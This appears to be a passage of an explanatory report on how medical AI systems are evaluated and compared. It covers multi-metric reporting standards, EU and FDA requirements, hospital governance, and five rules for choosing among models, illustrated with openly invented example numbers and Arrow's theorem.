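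PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework* reports that in November 2026 the medical publisher Medscape announced a score of 85.0% for its model on HealthBench Professional, compared with 69.2% for the best published rival. Medscape also claimed first place on the second version of NOHARM, with 88.6% against 86.2%. Changing the grader moved gpt-oss-120b's score on the original HealthBench by 16.3 points, slightly more than Medscape's 15.8-point lead on HealthBench Professional. Medscape's model may well be the best of those compared, but readers could only tell if the same grader had scored every model under the same rules for length, follow-up questions and refusals.

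## Reporting several measures, and ways to combine them

Most guidance for testing medical AI recommends multi-metric reporting, which means publishing several measures side by side without a fixed rule for combining them. This can reveal faults that don't show up in a headline metric, but it leaves readers to decide which system is better.

### What the main standards recommend

For clinical prediction models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a core set of four items: the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition.

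The plot of predicted risks, the least familiar item, shows how far the two groups' risks overlap. It would also reveal a model that places every patient above the decision threshold, which can happen even when the AUROC is good.

Researchers may report sensitivity and specificity, or the two predictive values, but only as extras. Van Calster and colleagues want confidence intervals where possible, except for clinical utility, where statisticians disagree about their use. They warn against the net reclassification improvement, a popular measure of whether a new model moves patients into more suitable risk groups, because it is improper.

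The core set is sometimes enough to choose between models without a rule for combining the measures. The recalibrated ADNEX has the same AUROC as the original, better calibration and a slightly higher net benefit at the 10% threshold, so it is the better choice for decisions at that threshold. But when one model has the better AUROC and another has the better calibration plot, two hospitals can both follow the recommendation and choose different models.

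The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Under it, researchers should list every measure and plot they used, explain why they chose them, and report results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They should also say where to find the study protocol, or say that they didn't prepare one.

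The TRIPOD+AI checklist covers reporting and doesn't prescribe how to test a model. It mentions discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples. A team could rank its models by F1, explain why, and still comply. The checklist therefore makes a poor choice of measure easier to spot but does not prevent it.

In medical imaging, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) provides a framework for choosing measures based on the task. It asks researchers to begin with a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task that includes whether the outline, volume or centre of a structure matters most, how large the structures are, and whether an image might contain none. Researchers then place the task in one of four categories: classifying whole images, detecting objects, labelling every pixel, or outlining each object separately. A decision tree then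 leads them to a suitable set of measures, with advice on how to apply them.

The type of task matters because a measure suited to one type can badly mislead in another. Suppose a scan shows one large tumour of 1,000 pixels and nine small ones of 10 pixels each. Software that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the others has a Dice coefficient of 2,000/2,090, or 0.96, even though it found only one of the ten tumours. If the doctor needs to know how many tumours there are, treating the task as detection would expose the failure.

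The size of a structure also affects the Dice coefficient. Missing one pixel of a 400-pixel structure lowers it from 1 to 0.999, while missing one pixel of a 4-pixel structure lowers it to 0.86. An average over both kinds of structure would mostly reflect the small ones.

Metrics Reloaded gives researchers less freedom to choose a flattering measure, because two teams with the same fingerprint should arrive at similar sets of measures. But it has no general rule for choosing a winner when the measures in a set disagree.

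Guidance for developers already covers much of what is needed to define a headline metric. De Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare*, reviewed 72 guidance documents. The documents advise developers to establish at the outset which action will follow from a prediction, what would count as clinical success, and what harm prediction errors could do. A team that had done this could usually state a decision threshold.

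### What regulators and hospitals ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*). The Act doesn't specify a metric, so providers largely choose their own.

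These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Medical devices have the later date, and the law firm Taylor Wessing stresses that manufacturers will have to comply with both the AI Act and the existing device rules.

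A European technical standard on accuracy and robustness could narrow the choice of metrics, but it was still in development when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote its guide to the subject.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft does not bind manufacturers, but it is the clearest statement of what the agency wants to see.

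The measures depend on what the device produces. For a yes-or-no result, the draft suggests sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, which measure how much a result changes the odds of disease. For a risk score, it suggests calibration plots, ROC curves and decision curves. Labels should also describe performance in important subgroups and at each threshold that users can select.

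Manufacturers should choose their main measures and acceptance criteria before the study. For example, they may have to show that the lower end of a confidence interval is above a set goal. If the goal is 80% sensitivity, a device that finds 45 of 50 cases fails because its interval starts at about 79%. A device that finds 180 of 200 cases passes because its interval starts at about 85%, although both found 90% of cases.

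The draft also covers devices that reject poor-quality images. It describes two skin disease detectors that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more images and will probably score better, because many of the rejected images may be difficult cases. The FDA suggests repeating the analysis, counting every rejected case as wrong. A headline metric could include the same rule.

Manufacturers may summarise all this in a model card, a short standard description of a device and its limitations. The FDA provides an example but does not require one. Under accuracy, the example suggests sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. None of these would show that a model systematically underestimates risk, so a manufacturer that copied the example could leave out calibration.

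The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate generative AI medical devices before and after they reach the market. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether some of these devices should have to show competence in their intended clinical tasks.

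Hospitals also set their own criteria. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, describe a committee at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The committee requires each model to be tested on the hospital's own data and reviewed by clinicians. It then considers statistical measures such as sensitivity, as well as alarm rate, fairness, cost-effectiveness and the effect on patients' health. After a model goes into use, staff keep checking it, particularly its calibration.

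The committee has no formula for combining these criteria, and some of its decisions would not fit one. One model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the extra shift. It retired the model although the predictions were still sound.

None of these regulators or hospitals names a single metric for all medical AI. They mostly decide whether one system is acceptable for one use, which doesn't require ranking systems.

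### The costs of a long list

Reporting several measures can produce a lot of numbers. If a manufacturer reports four measures at three thresholds for eight groups of patients, a buyer gets 96 results, each with a confidence interval. A buyer comparing three devices has to read 288.

The FDA draft cites research in which model cards increased users' trust and understanding, but it also warns that more information can sometimes make a device harder to understand. Neither point shows whether buyers who see more measures choose better devices. Increased trust is not good evidence that they do, because a clear description of a bad device should reduce trust.

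Counting which model wins on more measures can mislead. The earlier comparison of the two ADNEX versions used nine summary measures. The recalibrated model did better on three, the original did better on four, and they tied on two. The original would win the count, but only because four of the nine measures were improper. A short list of sound measures is therefore safer than a long one.

Authors can also emphasise whichever result suits them. Collins and colleagues cite reviews showing that studies of prediction models are prone to "spin", or overinterpretation. If two equally good models are compared on four measures that vary independently by chance, the probability that each model leads on at least one is seven in eight. Real measures are correlated, so the probability is lower in practice, but both developers will often be able to claim a lead on some measure.

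Reporting every measure at least lets readers check the advertised result against the others. Readers will have much more trouble detecting a measure that researchers calculated but left out.

Reporting several measures still leaves conflicts between them unresolved. This may not matter to a committee like UW Health's, which can discuss the trade-offs and choose for its own patients. But a competition has to name a winner, and a small clinic may have nobody to weigh the results.

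### Five rules and three invented models

There are several ways to choose a model using a set of measures. The example below uses invented numbers for three models tested on the same 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. Doctors could use a model to refer patients to a specialist at a threshold of 5%, or to recommend surgery at a threshold of 30%.

| Measure (invented values) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
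|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Average calibration error, in percentage points (lower is better) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Net benefit at 5%, for referral | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| Net benefit at 30%, for surgery | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.065 |

All three models are better than treating everyone or no one at both thresholds, but five reasonable rules for choosing among them give different answers.

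| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Composite of the four measures with equal weights | A (0.69, against 0.55 for B and 0.38 for C) |
| Best average rank | B (1.75, against 2.00 for A and 2.25 for C) |
| Keep every model that no other beats on all measures | A, B and C |
| Highest net benefit for surgery, if calibration error is at most 5 points | C |
| A separate headline metric for each decision | B for referral, A for surgery |

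### Weighted composites

A composite puts all the measures on one scale and averages them. Here the worst model on each measure gets 0, the best gets 1, and the other gets a value in proportion to where it falls between them. Model A's AUROC becomes (0.86 − 0.80)/(0.87 − 0.80), or 0.86. Its four rescaled values are 0.86, 0, 0.90 and 1, which average 0.69.

The weights can change which system wins. If calibration counted for half the total and the other three measures shared the rest, C would score highest with 0.58, against 0.46 for A and 0.43 for B.

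The scaling can also change the result. If C's developer withdrew, B would have the better value on three of the four measures and would win by 0.75 to 0.25, although neither A nor B had changed. Organisers can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, but the choice of ends affects how much each measure counts. If the AUROC scale ran from 0.5 to 1, the scaled gap between A and C on that measure would shrink from 0.86 to 0.12, and AUROC would have much less influence on the result.

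Measures like AUROC and net benefit are hard to combine because there is no natural way to convert a point of AUROC into net true positives. A composite of the two also mixes statistical performance with clinical value, and Van Calster and colleagues criticize the partial AUROC for the same reason. HealthBench has a similar problem when it adds points for thoroughness to penalties for danger.

Some composites are less arbitrary. The Brier score and its weighted version also combine discrimination and calibration, but the weight given to each decision threshold determines how the two trade off. A weighted sum of proper measures on fixed scales is also proper, because predicting the correct risks gives the best expected score on each measure.

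### Averaged ranks and Arrow's theorem

Averaging ranks avoids the choice of scale. This method ranks the models on each measure and picks the one with the best average rank. Model B ranks first on AUROC and referral, second on calibration and third on surgery, so its average rank is 1.75.

The drawback is that ranks don't reflect the size of each lead. For every 1,000 patients, B leads A by one net true positive for referral, and A leads B by 30 for surgery. A's lead is 30 times as large but counts for only two places instead of one, and it counts for two only because C ranks between them.

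Competitors can exploit this. Suppose A's developer also enters two slightly worse copies of A, which rank just behind it on every measure. B drops from third to fifth for surgery, and its average rank worsens to 2.25. A now wins with an average rank of 2.00.

This weakness is an instance of a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow was studying elections, where voters rank candidates and a rule combines their rankings into one. For medical AI, the measures take the place of the voters and the models take the place of the candidates. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule can produce a consistent overall ranking from every possible set of individual rankings and also meet these conditions:

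- If every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders those two, and not on which other models are in the comparison.
- No single measure decides the whole ranking regardless of the others.

Average ranks meet the first and last conditions but break the one about other models, as the copies of A show. Deciding each pair of models by a majority of the measures would meet that condition, but it can produce a cycle. If three measures rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

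Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of its conditions for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't follow that every way of combining measures is arbitrary. The theorem doesn't show how often a real ranking would change, and when the measures mostly agree, the average rank may cause no problems.

The theorem also applies only to rules that use just the order of the models. It makes sense to add results that share a unit, such as net true positives from two hospitals that make the same decision at the same threshold, and entering a third model then can't change the order of the first two. AUROC and calibration error are both numbers, but someone still has to judge how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

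A headline metric breaks the condition that no single measure decides the ranking. Arrow called a voter with that power a dictator. A dictator is unacceptable in an election because every voter has a claim to be heard, but ignoring a measure such as AUROC isn't unfair in that way. The objection still applies if the headline metric reflects the priorities of only some patients, since patients do have a claim to be heard.

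### Keeping every unbeaten system

Another rule keeps only the models on the Pareto frontier, as the InclusionMed comparison did for score and price, but uses every measure. It needs no weights and would remove the two copies of A.

This method often leaves too many models. If ten models had random results on unrelated measures, an average of about three would remain with two measures and about seven with four. Positive correlation between measures reduces these numbers. In the invented example, the method eliminates no models, because each is best on at least one measure.

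The rule also eliminates a model that is slightly worse than another on every measure, even if the gaps could be due to chance. It probably works best as a first step, with a margin for uncertainty, before people discuss the remaining models.

### Minimum requirements

A headline metric can also come with minimum requirements on other measures, which a system must meet before its headline score counts. In the example, the headline metric is net benefit for surgery, and a model's average calibration error must not exceed 5 points. Model A has the highest net benefit but exceeds the limit by one point, so Model C wins, with a higher net benefit than Model B.

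Under this rule, whether a model meets the requirement depends only on its own results, not on which other models are compared. The rule also shows how much net benefit is lost by imposing the requirement. Choosing C over A gives up 0.015 of net benefit, or 15 net true positives per 1,000 patients, in return for more accurate risk estimates. That could be worthwhile if doctors will tell patients their risks, but probably not if they will use only the classification.

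The disadvantage is the sharp cut-off. If the limit were 6 points, A would win, so organisers need a good reason for the limit they choose and enough data to measure calibration error reliably. They also need to decide whether developers may correct a model first, since a simple recalibration might bring A's calibration error below the limit.

The popular requirement that a test find at least 90% of cancers, which Van Calster and colleagues discuss, is hard to defend because it ignores how many false positives are needed to get there. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the decision threshold is 10%. One model finds 178 of the cancers (89%) with 160 false positives, and another finds 182 (91%) with 400. Only the second meets the requirement, but it produces 240 more false positives to find four more cancers. That is 60 for each extra cancer, when the threshold implies that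 at most nine are acceptable.

A minimum requirement makes more sense for something the headline metric leaves out. A risk model could be required to have at least as much net benefit in each patient group as the best simple policy. A language model could have a limit on the share of its answers that could cause severe harm, so that a thorough but dangerous model can't win on its rubric score.

### A headline metric for each decision

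The last rule uses a separate headline metric for each clinical decision, such as net benefit at that decision's threshold, instead of one ranking for every purpose. In the example, B is the best model for referral and A is the best for surgery, and these results don't contradict each other.

Real models also inform more than one decision. Besides guiding the choice of operation, ADNEX can help doctors elsewhere decide whether to refer a woman to a cancer centre. An unnecessary referral does less harm than an unnecessary operation, so the two uses may need different thresholds, and a different model may be best for each.

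This rule requires more preparation than the others. Somebody has to list the decisions, agree on a threshold or a range of thresholds for each, and update them when treatments change. Developers could define decisions so narrowly that every model is best at one, which would again let them choose a flattering measure. A guideline committee or competition organiser with no stake in the models would be a better choice to write the list.

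The rule doesn't help a hospital that can afford only one system for several decisions. In the example, B would be the better purchase only if the hospital made more than 30 referral decisions for every decision about surgery. The threshold of 30 holds only if a correct decision about referral is worth as much as a correct decision about surgery. A hospital that can run both systems doesn't have to make that assumption.
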